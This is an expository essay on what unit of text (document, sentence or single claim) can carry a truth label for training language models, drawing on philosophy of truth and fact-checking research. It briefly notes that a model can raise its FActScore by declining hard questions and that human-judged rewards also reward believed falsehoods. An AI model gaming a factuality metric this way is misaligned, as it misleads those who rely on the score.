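# What Unit of Text Can Carry a Truth Label for Training Language Models

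## What a truth label is and what a unit must do

A truth label marks a piece of text as true, false, or neither. The text that one label covers is its unit, which can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence, or a single claim within a sentence. The choice of unit affects the labels. For example, "Paris is in France and Oslo is in Spain" is labeled "false" if the unit is the whole sentence, but if each claim is a unit, the first is labeled "true" and the second "false".

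Truth labels interest people who train language models because the models learn mainly by predicting the next word in very large collections of text, and the errors in that text are not marked. Training therefore rewards a model for predicting a widespread mistake just as it does for predicting a fact. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Prompts that asked for accurate answers helped a good deal, but the model would still say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

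### What the labels are for

Developers can use truth labels to filter false text out of the training data, or they can keep that text and annotate it as false. Evans and colleagues list both options and also describe using labels as rewards. The model produces answers, people judge whether the answers are true, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the model towards answers that the judges accept. The weakness of this method is that it also rewards false answers if the judges believe them. Evans and colleagues suggest that as systems come to know more than their judges, the judges may become as poorly equipped to assess answers as a hunter-gatherer asked whether "birds evolved from dinosaurs" is true.

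A more recent use is to build a dataset from which a model learns to estimate what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model on statements that are each marked as a direct observation or as a claim that some agent made. The model would learn to assign probabilities to other statements.

In all of these uses, the label depends on whether the text is true, regardless of whether the writer was sincere. A sincere mistake therefore gets "false", and a lie that happens to be correct gets "true". Evans and colleagues make the same distinction for AI systems, calling a system truthful if what it states is true and honest if it states only what it believes.

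### Sentences, utterances and propositions

The words "It is raining here" are not enough to determine whether the sentence is true. Someone labeling it would also want to know who wrote it, where, and when. Philosophers have terms for this missing information.

A sentence is a string of words in some language, and the same sentence can occur any number of times. An utterance is a sentence used on a particular occasion. For example, Anna makes an utterance when she tells a friend "It is raining here" in Vancouver at noon on 15 January 2000. A proposition is what a speaker says with an utterance. Anna's proposition is that it is raining in Vancouver at noon on 15 January 2000. If Ben says the same words at the same moment in Sacramento, he uses the same sentence but expresses a different proposition, which may be false while Anna's is true. Anna's friend can express Anna's proposition the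 next day in other words or in French.

Philosophers call the things that can be true or false truth-bearers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* compares several candidates. If sentences in the abstract were truth-bearers, "I like chocolate" would be both true and false, since Jack likes chocolate and Jill does not. Particular occurrences of sentences avoid that contradiction, but there are too few of them. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, and nobody will ever describe more than a tiny share of them, though there are presumably truths about the rest. Propositions have neither problem, and the encyclopedia adopts them, partly because more philosophers favour them and partly for convenience. However, there is no settled rule for when two sentences express the same proposition and when they express two similar ones.

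This gap in philosophical theory is a daily problem for a labelling project, because annotators who fill in the place and time in Anna's "It is raining here" have to decide whether they have changed what she said.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) reports that the dispute over truth-bearers, the things that can be true or false, has become less heated. Interpreted sentences, propositions, beliefs and acts of assertion form a "tight circle" because each is meaningful and makes a claim about the world, and each is true or false depending on whether the world is as claimed. A labeller can therefore use any of them as a unit without settling the metaphysical question, provided its meaning is fixed. A training corpus, however, contains bare strings of words, which cannot serve as units because their meaning is not fixed without context. Either the context must be supplied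 with the string or somebody must write it into the string.

Harold Joachim, a British idealist writing in 1906, held that only the "whole complete truth" is true. On his view, no small unit could be completely true, because a single judgement gets its content from the system it belongs to and is true only to a degree. Few labelling projects could use this as a theory of truth, but its premise about content is harder to dismiss, since taking a sentence out of its surroundings can change what a reader takes it to mean.

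The word "proposition" has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists four roles for propositions: the primary bearer of truth-value, the object of belief, what a "that" clause refers to, and the meaning of a sentence. It expresses doubt that one kind of thing can fill all four. People who check facts mostly speak of claims instead. A claim is one thing that a text presents as true and that somebody could check.

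### A thought and its assertion

Context settles what Anna's words mean. Whether she is putting them forward as true is a separate question. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, the German logician Gottlob Frege observed that people confuse expressing a thought with asserting that it is true, because a declarative sentence usually does both. He used "thought" for the content that can be true or false, not for the mental act of thinking. A person can grasp a thought without taking a view on whether it is true. To judge is to recognise inwardly that the thought is true, and to assert is to communicate that recognition.

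A speaker can express a thought without asserting it when the sentence expressing it is part of a longer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." The speaker asserts the whole conditional. The words "it is raining" express the same thought as they would on their own, but the speaker leaves open whether it is raining, so a dry day would not show that the speaker was wrong.

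Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, gave the name "the Frege point" to the observation that the same proposition can occur asserted in one place and unasserted in another. He argued for it with a simple inference: if it is raining, the street is wet; it is raining; so the street is wet. The inference works only if the clause after "if" and the second premise have the same content, although the speaker asserts only the second. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had resisted this because he thought an "unasserted statement" was a contradiction in terms. He compared the clauses of a conditional to a licence to export bicycles, which is not itself a bicycle. Geach blamed the whole difficulty on the word "statement". He also argued from sentences with "or". The truth of "it is raining or it is snowing" depends on the truth of its two halves, but a speaker who asserts the whole asserts neither half,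 so the halves must be true or false without anyone asserting them.

If Geach is right, and the case against him on this point looks thin, a truth label records whether the content of a piece of text is true, not whether the author asserts it. An assertion is a claim the author puts forward as true; an embedded claim appears in the text without the author's backing, for instance after "if" or inside a quotation. On a dry day, "false" is the correct label for the content of "it is raining" in the sentence about umbrella salesmen, but it would be a mistake to count that label against the author or to filter out the sentence because of it.

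A labeller also cannot find the assertions by searching for a particular word, because ordinary language has no sign reserved for assertion. Geach noted that even "it is true that" can follow an "if" without any change of meaning. Readers of nonfiction presume that an author asserts a declarative sentence standing by itself between full stops, though various things can upset this presumption. The presumption does not apply to fiction, and Frege suggested the term "mock thoughts" for what fiction expresses.

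### True, and supported by a source

A labelling project does not need to settle what "true" means. Evans and colleagues use a minimal account, on which the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and set aside deeper theories. The practical problem is that nobody can compare a sentence with the world directly. A verifier, meaning the person or model that gives the verdict, instead compares the claim with evidence, which is usually more text.

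According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), designers of fact-checking systems usually assume that a source, such as Wikipedia, is trustworthy. The system treats whatever it can retrieve from that source as evidence, and counts a claim as true if it coheres with the evidence. Because many systems never assess the evidence itself, Guo et al. often prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

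Suppose it rained at noon, but the airport's gauge had jammed and its log records a dry day. Anna's claim is then true but refuted by the log. If the log has no entry for noon, her claim is true but unsupported. Real labels show the second pattern. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who introduced *FACTSCORE*, a method for scoring model-written biographies against Wikipedia, examined 30 statements that annotators had marked "not supported". In seven of them, no single sentence contradicted the statement. The annotators had read the whole page and, often, not found something they expected it to mention. Such an omission is decent evidence that a claim about a famous film role is false, but rather poor evidence against a claim about a minor donation to charity.

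Newer schemes have more verdicts, but the verdicts still describe evidence. One scheme in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a comparison of systems across several benchmarks, has four: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or conflicts. On AVeriTeC, the benchmark that uses all four, the extra category introduced ambiguity, and the models chose "refutes" too often. On a set of social-media claims about climate, the models tended to label evidence insufficient when it supported the claim in different words. Such a label therefore depends on both the source and how well the verifier interprets it.

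Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said that most of the misinformation they handle is neither simply true nor simply false. Readers grasp one-word verdicts at once, but longer verdicts can specify which part of a claim is wrong. Guo and colleagues cite an example from a 2020 debate, in which Donald Trump said of manufacturing jobs that he had "brought back 700,000" and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact rated the two claims together as "False". By its own figures, manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. The single verdict doesn't distinguish Trump's exaggeration of a real gain from his denial of one about twice as large.

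For training, it is probably safest to store the name of the source with the verdict. Developers should know that a model trained on the label "supported by Wikipedia" learns what Wikipedia supports.

### The tests a unit must pass

A unit is useful for training if it can be true or false, a reader can understand it without the surrounding text, someone can check it, different annotators give it the same label, the label can be traced to particular words in the text, and labelling it is affordable. No unit does well on all six.

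A unit must be either true or false, which excludes requests such as "Please close the window" and much other text. A unit can meet this requirement even if nobody can check it. Guo and colleagues give the example "I woke up at 7 am today", which nobody can check because there is no evidence to collect. Labelling this claim "neither", like the request about the window, is a mistake because the claim is true or false even though we don't know which.

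"It is raining here" does not stand alone until someone adds the place and time. Adding them makes another requirement harder to meet, because the rewritten sentence contains words, such as "Vancouver" and a date, that are not in the original. A developer who wants to delete, tag or penalise the original has to know which of its words the label applies to, so every rewritten claim needs a pointer back to its source. Filtering and rewards need this pointer. It matters less for a dataset of free-standing statements, though it still lets people look up where a statement came from.

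Agreement between annotators can be measured, though two annotators who agree can both be wrong. Min and colleagues had two annotators label each item in a tenth of their material, and the pairs agreed on between 88 and 96 per cent of the labels, depending on which system had written the biographies. They had avoided a "partly supported" label because its definition can be subjective and can lower agreement. They also chose biographies because these contain few debatable statements, so one should expect lower agreement on political argument.

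Human labeling is also expensive. Guo and colleagues report that a professional fact-checker can spend several hours or even days on one claim. Min and colleagues paid far less, about $4 for a biography averaging 110 to 155 words, but they used Wikipedia as the only source and had a model do the first division into claims. At that rate, labeling a corpus of a trillion words would cost more than $25 billion. Models have to do the labeling at that scale, with people checking samples, so for most of the text the unit must be one that a model can judge.

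Meeting some of these requirements makes others harder to meet. Smaller units are less likely to mix true and false claims, which helps annotators agree, but they depend more on the surrounding text, need more rewriting, and require more checks.

### The Harrow Bridge passage

A short invented passage lets us compare different units on the same words. The numbers are for reference and are not part of the text.

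> (1) The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day. (2) Mayor Ellis said last week that it is perfectly safe. (3) If the cables failed, the deck would fall within seconds. (4) Sure, and the rust is just decoration. (5) In Dana Reed's novel, the bridge collapses in 1987. (6) It has never been closed for repairs.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, carries 28,000 vehicles a day, and has never closed for repairs or collapsed. Mayor Ellis said last week that it is perfectly safe, but inspectors found corroded cables and rated it unsafe. Their engineering model shows that the deck would fall within seconds if the cables failed. In Dana Reed's novel, however, the bridge collapses in 1987.

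We stipulate the facts for this one passage, so "true" and "supported" do not differ here. If two ways of labelling the passage give different results, they must differ in the unit they label or in how they treat what the author does not assert.

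## Telling text that can be true or false from text that cannot

All six sentences about the Harrow Bridge have the grammar of statements, but most web text is more mixed. A forum thread about the same bridge might contain "Hi all", "Is it open on Sunday?", "Take the ferry instead", "Ugliest bridge in the county" and one post reporting that the east lane closed on Monday. An annotator can label only the post about the lane true or false without argument, so the first step is to set aside greetings, questions, commands, advice and expressions of taste. Researchers in automated fact-checking call this step claim detection.

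### Claims, checkable claims and claims worth checking

Whether a text makes a claim, whether anyone can check the claim, and whether it is worth checking are separate questions, but datasets often use a single label for all three. For example, "I woke up at 7 am today" is a claim that not everyone can check, while "The Earth orbits the Sun" is one that anyone can check but no fact-checker would consider worth checking.

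A claim of any kind can also be uncheckable because part of it is missing from the text. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of language models as fact-checkers in several languages, treats a claim as unverifiable if it is cut off or depends on an image or video, and separately labels whether the text frames the claim as fact or opinion. For example, the caption "This is the Harrow Bridge after the storm" is true or false, but a labeller who sees only the words cannot tell which.

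Fact-checkers select claims that are worth checking because they have too many to check them all. *Propositional claim detection* (Nenno, 2024) reports that the British organisation Full Fact got about 80,000 claims a day by running claim detection on parliamentary debates and social media. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in 16 languages, counts a claim as check-worthy if it matters for public welfare, is disputed, could change opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. Trivial claims and common knowledge do not count, and the dataset labels every sentence sampled from Wikipedia "not check-worthy". A developer who used this filter to choose training text would therefore discard encyclopedia sentences and keep rumours such as the claim that a vaccine alters your DNA.

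People also disagree about which claims are worth checking. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) compared five datasets, each with its own criterion. Agreement between annotators, where the datasets' creators had measured it, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.75 on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two lowest scores came from datasets with topic-specific criteria, one for environmental claims and one for COVID-19 news. For truth labels, check-worthiness is useful mainly for deciding which claims human checkers should see first.

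### Two sets of annotation rules

Nenno first asks what would satisfy a sentence. The statement "Japan has about 125 million inhabitants" is satisfied if its words match the world. A minister's pledge to offer more digital services is satisfied if the government makes the world match the words. An apology can't be satisfied in either way.

On this basis, the annotation rules define four classes. Sentences meant to match the world are assertions if they are in the present or past tense and predictions if they are in the future tense. Sentences that the world is meant to match are opinions, and everything else, such as questions and exclamations, is "other". This definition of opinion suits demands better than tastes, because "Chocolate ice cream is the best flavour" doesn't call for any change in the world. The coders also looked for signs of opinion such as "should" and "in my opinion", but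 both people and models still confused assertions with opinions more than any other pair.

"Assertion" here describes the form of a sentence, regardless of what its author meant. All six Harrow Bridge sentences would probably count as assertions, including the sarcastic one about the rust. The rules make the opposite error with rhetorical questions, where they miss claims. A presenter who asks whether an election was stolen may well be claiming that it was, but the rules classify the question as "other". Nenno accepts this shortcoming for now.

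*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system that identifies verifiable text with a prompted language model instead of a trained classifier. In the first stage, called Selection, the model receives a sentence, up to five sentences on either side, and the question the text was answering. It then rejects the sentence, returns it unchanged, or returns it without the unverifiable parts. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. Claimify runs this stage three times and passes the sentence on if the model finds verifiable content in at least two runs.

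The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the content is true or relevant and whether its pronouns are clear. The model should reject opinions, speculation, generic remarks, introductions, summaries and statements that some information is missing. Several of these can be true or false. For example, anyone with the source can check a statement in an answer that the source gives no opening date for a bridge. Fact-checkers lose little by skipping such a sentence, but in a training set a labeller should leave it unlabelled rather than mark it "neither".

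Claimify also has a second stage, called Disambiguation, that can reject a sentence because its meaning is uncertain. Suppose a sentence says that AI has advanced solar power and farming at two companies. This could mean both fields at each company, or one field at each. Claimify extracts claims only if readers who saw the context would probably agree on a reading. Otherwise it extracts nothing, even from the parts of the sentence that are clear. It rejected between 2.4 and 5.4 per cent of sentences this way, depending on the model. That seems a small loss for training data, since a wrong guess would attach a truth label to something the author never said.

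Trained people apply such rules fairly consistently. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft's Bing chatbot contained a factual claim. Agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. Nenno's four annotators, who labeled text from German newspapers, debates, manifestos and tweets, also reached 0.72 after training.

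### How well models detect claims

Nenno's best models scored 0.91 on F1 for the 5,373 sentences that at least two coders had seen and on which a majority agreed. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of items needing a flag that got one). When Nenno kept all 8,425 annotated sentences, scores were roughly 0.1 lower. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a pretraining corpus, which still contains disputed sentences.

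Bell (2025), in *Less Can be More*, tested whether claim detection needs a large model. The data were 12,997 sentences from American political speeches and debates and from published fact-checks, with 80 per cent used for training and the rest for testing. Bell then ran the same models, without further training, on 911 tweets, 63 per cent of which contained a verifiable claim. The last row of the table, which is not from Bell, gives the approximate score for answering "claim" every time.

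| Model | Accuracy, speeches and fact-checks | F1 | Accuracy, tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (110 million parameters) | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.633 | 0.774 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned (150 million) | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.637 | 0.776 |
| AFaCTA (125 million) | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.633 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.2, prompted (1 billion) | 0.571 | 0.640 | 0.607 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned (1 billion) | 0.850 | 0.839 | 0.634 | 0.774 |
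| Factcheck-GPT (prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.680 | 0.788 |
| "Claim" every time | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The smallest model did best on familiar text. On tweets, BERT's F1 fell moderately, to 0.774, which is what a program would get by calling every tweet a claim. Bell's rates imply that BERT rejected only three or four of the 337 tweets that made no claim. Factcheck-GPT, the best of the six, rejected fewer than a quarter of them. This may be partly because every sentence from the fact-checks in the training data was a claim, so the models could have learned that anything unlike a political speech is a claim.

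Other results are more encouraging. One of Nenno's models scored 0.82 on tweets despite having no social media in its training data. Hyben and colleagues found that small fine-tuned models outperformed 15 prompted language models at detecting check-worthy claims and performed well in four new languages, though the topics and types of text were much the same as in training. The large models in Bell's comparison are also much weaker than current ones. It is safest for a developer to test a detector on every kind of text it will be used on.

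### How much text makes claims

*Factcheck-Bench*, a widely used benchmark, suggests that nearly all text can be true or false. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) split 94 ChatGPT answers into 311 sentences and judged 277 of them, or 89 per cent, check-worthy. Of the 678 single claims in the answers, 661 were check-worthy, 16 were opinions, and one was not a claim. "Check-worthy" means little more than "factual" here, because the paper assumes that people who ask a model a question want to know whether every factual claim in the answer is true.

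Wang and colleagues wanted answers dense with facts and errors, rather than a typical sample, because annotating each answer took 15 to 30 minutes. They began with 45 examples, drawn from ChatGPT errors that users had posted on Twitter and from their own brainstorming. They then added answers from a public question set only if an automatic check found support for less than a fifth of the claims. The share of sentences containing a factual claim was lower in less selective samples, at 63 per cent in the Bing answers and 59 and 25 per cent in Bell's two sets of political speeches and debates, though the definitions also differed.

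None of this helps a developer much with the novels, forums and advertisements in a pretraining corpus. A novel consists largely of declarative sentences that its author does not assert, so a detector that relies on grammar would flag most of them as claims. Forum posts are full of questions, advice and fragments. An advertisement may contain one checkable price among praise for the product and instructions to call.

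The share of sentences that make claims also affects how far a detector can be trusted. Suppose a detector finds every claim but also wrongly flags a fifth of the other sentences. In text where 89 per cent of sentences make claims, about 98 per cent of the sentences it flags will be claims, but where only 10 per cent do, the figure drops to about 36 per cent. Developers therefore need to label a random sample from each part of their corpus by hand before relying on a detector.

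### Hard cases

Predictions are claims, and Nenno separates them only because fact-checkers often cannot verify them yet. But much of a training corpus is old, and a forecast made in 1994 about 1998 can now be checked as easily as any other statement about 1998, provided the labeller knows its date. It is hard to think of evidence that would refute vaguer speculation, such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare", which Claimify rejects.

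Claimify keeps a prediction that the text attributes to somebody, treating it as a fact about what that person said. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does the same, and excludes hypotheticals that nobody is quoted as saying. Its rules would probably exclude the Harrow Bridge sentence about the cables failing, even though the inspectors can use their engineering model to determine whether it is true.

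Vague terms make sentences harder to annotate, but they usually don't stop a sentence from being true or false. Nenno's coders struggled with "Germany was a driver of the international process", and were instructed to treat such sentences as assertions when in doubt. Claimify also accepts vague sentences, because being vague is different from having two meanings. This seems right, since a vague claim can still be clearly false. Mayor Ellis's "perfectly safe" does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but a bridge with corroded cables and an unsafe rating is not safe by any reasonable standard. A vague sentence needs to go without a verdict only when the case is borderline.

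Both sets of rules treat moral judgements as opinions. Claimify rejects "Technological progress should be inclusive", and Nenno lists "should" and "must" as marks of opinion. This is convenient for fact-checkers, but philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements can be true. Moral sentences also fit the pattern of inference that Geach used for rain and wet streets: if slavery is wrong, the laws protecting it were unjust; slavery is wrong; so those laws were unjust. Labelling moral sentences "not assessed" rather than "neither" avoids taking a side on whether they can be true.

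Many sentences that express an opinion also state a fact. A sentence might praise John, the CEO of a company, as an example of good leadership. Claimify keeps only the claim that John is the CEO. Nenno's coders gave each sentence one class, based on the main clause when its clauses differed. They would label the whole sentence about John an opinion, so the checkable part would go unlabelled.

### For and against a third label

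A developer could delete any text that makes no claim and label the rest "true" or "false", but the training data would then contain no examples of text that should get neither verdict. Keeping some of the text that makes no claim, with the label "neither", would provide those examples.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They used 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. In 6,252 of these statements, the names or words were invented, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the correct label was "neither". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled the invented ones true or false, although they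 could abstain. Probes trained on all three classes did much better.

The models also did not represent "true" and "false" as opposite ends of one scale. On one scale, the best probe's directions for the two would occupy a single dimension. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions they occupy, was 1.93 out of a possible 2. Pushing a model's activity along the "true" direction affected the correct word differently from a random word, so the model seems to use this information. But one of the two-class probes produced nearly as large an effect, so this result is only weak evidence for three classes over two.

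Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study supports a label for what a model does not know, not for text that cannot be true or false. Their "neither" label covers any statement that the model has too little support to classify as true or false. An ordinary fact missing from the training data would qualify until the model learned it, whereas "Hello!" has no truth value however much a model learns. The datasets contain only short English statements relating two things, with no greetings, questions or moral judgements.

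A catch-all label is also hard to apply. Nenno at first had a fifth class for claims that nobody could check, such as "There is always hope". Coders confused it with both assertions and opinions, and Nenno eventually dropped it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, instead uses a graded scale. It rates the checkability of whole articles from 1, for pure opinion, to 5, for text full of separately falsifiable claims. A score of 3 shows that an article is mixed, but not which sentences to label.

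It would be better to record, as Wang and colleagues do, both what kind of statement the text is and, if it makes a factual claim, whether that claim is true, false or lacks enough evidence to judge. A labeler could then record a missing picture or an unclear meaning as the reason for giving no verdict. "Neither" would apply only to greetings, questions, commands and similar text. Simple rules based on punctuation can find many of these. A developer can give even these a truth label by rewriting them as reports of what somebody said. For example, "Hello!" can become "Somebody said 'Hello!'", which is true.

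## Labelling whole documents, sentences or single claims

After setting aside text that makes no claims, a developer has to decide how much of the rest each label should cover. The coarsest option is one label for everything from a source, such as a website. Finer labels apply to a document, a paragraph, a sentence, a single claim, or just the words that make a claim false.

### Sources and documents

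Rating sources takes little work because a small number of them supply much of the text. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries contained 61,212 links to 7,479 websites. The 100 most cited websites received 57 per cent of the links, so rating those 100 would provide a label for more than half of the links.

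Among the links Xu and colleagues studied, YouTube was the most common website, and a single rating for it would have to cover both university lectures and hoaxes. The main set of credibility scores they used covered only 60 per cent of the links, mostly because it omits social platforms and company websites.

A document also cannot take its label from the sources it cites, because a summary can misreport a credible source. Xu and colleagues checked whether the summaries reported the linked pages accurately and found that accuracy had little to do with how credible the pages were.

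Labelling each document separately at least lets the lecture and the hoax get different labels, and it requires only one verdict per document. The amount of information lost depends on how many claims a document makes and how the errors are spread among them.

### FActScore and the number of claims in a text

Min and colleagues developed FActScore because verdicts on whole texts were too crude. In their example, a source supports two thirds of the claims in one model's answer and a tenth of those in another's. Both answers fail if every claim has to be right. FActScore instead splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and measures what share of them a source supports. ("Atomic claims" is a better name, since many of them are false.) For a text y that makes the set of claims A, and a source C such as Wikipedia, the score is

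f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ<sub>a∈A</sub> 1[a is supported by C]

Here |A| is the number of claims, and the last term is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts x that the model M answers:

FActScore(M) = E[f(M(x)) | M answers x]

Because refusals don't count, a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. The definition also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that, with claims weighted equally, the score drops by only 5 to 7 per cent when a response gets its key information wrong.

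In the original human study in 2023, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, split the biographies into claims, annotators corrected the splits, and a second group labelled each claim. The study cost about $4 per biography, and annotators agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of labels. InstructGPT's biographies scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT's 58.3, and those of Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 claims each and 4.4 per sentence, and 40 per cent of their sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. These systems are long out of date, but the counts show how many claims ordinary expository prose can hold.

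### Why coarse labels fail

If each claim in a text is true with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n claims are true is p<sup>n</sup>. When p is 0.9, a sentence with 4.4 claims is wholly true about 63 per cent of the time, and a biography with 34.7 claims about 2.6 per cent of the time. A strict document label would mark 97 per cent of the biographies false, although nine tenths of their claims are true. Half of the biographies would pass only if 98 per cent of claims were true.

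Real errors are not independent, partly because models know some subjects better than others. In 2023, ChatGPT's FActScore was 80 per cent for the best-known people and 16 per cent for the most obscure. Suppose that half of the biographies are about famous people, with 99 per cent of claims true, and half are about obscure people, with 81 per cent true. The average is still 90 per cent, but about 35 per cent of biographies are wholly true, compared with 2.6 per cent when every claim has the same independent 90 per cent chance of being true. The share of sentences that are wholly true rises only from 63 to 68 per cent. At the extreme, if all the claims in a biography were true or false together, 90 per cent of biographies would be wholly true, and one label per biography would be as informative as one per claim.

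Errors also cluster within sentences. If someone never attended Oxford, a sentence about her time there is likely to get her subject and graduation year wrong too. If errors were independent, about 89 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences would be mixed at its score of 58.3 per cent, but Min and colleagues observed 40 per cent.

Errors still cluster in more recent data, but less strongly. The Google summaries made about 13 claims each, and 89 per cent of the claims were consistent with the linked pages. If errors were independent, about 22 per cent of summaries would contain no mistakes, but Xu and colleagues found 42 per cent. Some of this difference arises because the summaries vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be wrong. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 1,448 conversations in which chatbots made 12,681 claims, of which 95.7 per cent scored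 above 50 for accuracy. If errors were independent, every claim would score above 50 in about 68 per cent of conversations, but this happened in 75 per cent.

Thus a quarter of those conversations would fail a strict label, even though fewer than one claim in twenty failed. This result also depends on the cutoff, because more than half of the failing claims scored exactly 50 and would have passed under a slightly more lenient rule.

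### How often current models' sentences are mixed

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models the relevant sections of medical guidelines and asked them 222 clinical questions. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation, and another model judged whether the quotation supported all, some or none of the sentence. Among sentences with a genuine quotation, the share with only partial support ranged from 21 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 66 per cent for Kimi K3. It was 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 62 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In one case, Claude Opus 5 recommended advising a patient about daily low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation didn't mention when to start.

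Most of this mixing came from quotations that were too short. The judge model then searched the guideline sections for evidence to support the rest of each sentence. It found enough for 316 of the 399 partly supported sentences from Claude Opus 5. After this search, 13 per cent of Claude Opus 5's quoted sentences were still partly supported, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.4. Both figures are far below ChatGPT's 40 per cent, but better models don't account for all of the improvement, because ChatGPT had written its biographies from memory.

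A sentence that mixes supported and unsupported claims may contain nothing false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports verdicts on 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims judged true fell from 94 to 56 per cent, while the share judged false stayed below 2 per cent and the rest were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model was not making more false claims about obscure subjects, but the verdicts can't establish this because some of the unverifiable claims may be false. They do show that a low support rate can mostly reflect missing evidence.

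### Two ways to label a mixed sentence

A labeller can call a mixed sentence "partly supported", or call it "false" on the rule that one false part makes the whole false.

The strict rule, which labels a sentence false if any claim in it is false, is logically correct when the claims are joined with "and". It also suits a developer who wants only true text, because every claim in a sentence labelled true is true. But the label "false" conveys very little, since it applies equally to a sentence with one wrong date and to a complete invention. The rule also discourages detail, because adding a correct claim can never improve a sentence's label, while adding a false one can change it from true to false.

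A milder version of the rule counts only serious errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2024 and 2025, reports that 12.7 per cent of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0 per cent of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 in its thinking mode, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 per cent. GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per response, so if its errors were independent, about 29 per cent of its responses would contain at least one error. Either the errors cluster heavily or most are minor, and the chart doesn't show which. A developer who adopts this rule also needs annotators to agree on what counts as major.

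A "partly supported" label at least distinguishes a mixed sentence from an invented one. Disagreement among annotators about when to use it now looks like less of a problem. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 sentences, defining "partially supported" as support for some but not all of a sentence's points. Agreement was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Both annotators were study authors, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

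A bigger problem is that "partial" means different things in different datasets. The judge in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had to mark a claim "partial" if anything in it went beyond the cited passages. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, calls an answer partially supported if it omits part of the reference answer, even when everything in it is correct. A developer who combined these datasets would give the same label to complete answers with unsupported details and to accurate but incomplete ones.

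The label also doesn't show how much of a sentence is wrong. A sentence with ten claims gets the same label whether one of them is false or nine are. Storing the fraction of supported claims, as FActScore does for whole texts, would distinguish these cases, but a developer needs labels on individual claims to find the false ones.

### Labels on claims and words

*WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) labelled Wikipedia text at the level of sentences, claims and words, using the articles cited in each sentence as the evidence. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into claims, three on average, and crowd workers marked each claim as supported, partially supported or not supported. If a claim was partially supported, they also marked the words that lacked support. The claim labels then determined the sentence's label, which was supported if all its claims were, not supported if none had any support,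 and partially supported otherwise.

| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Claim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

These percentages are not typical of Wikipedia, because Kamoi and colleagues discarded sentences that GPT-3.5 had split into only one claim or more than six, and sentences whose claims a simple model had all classified as supported. They kept 16 per cent of the original sentences. The rows are still useful to compare because both describe the same text. Splitting the sentences into claims reduced the partially supported share from 55 to 18 per cent.

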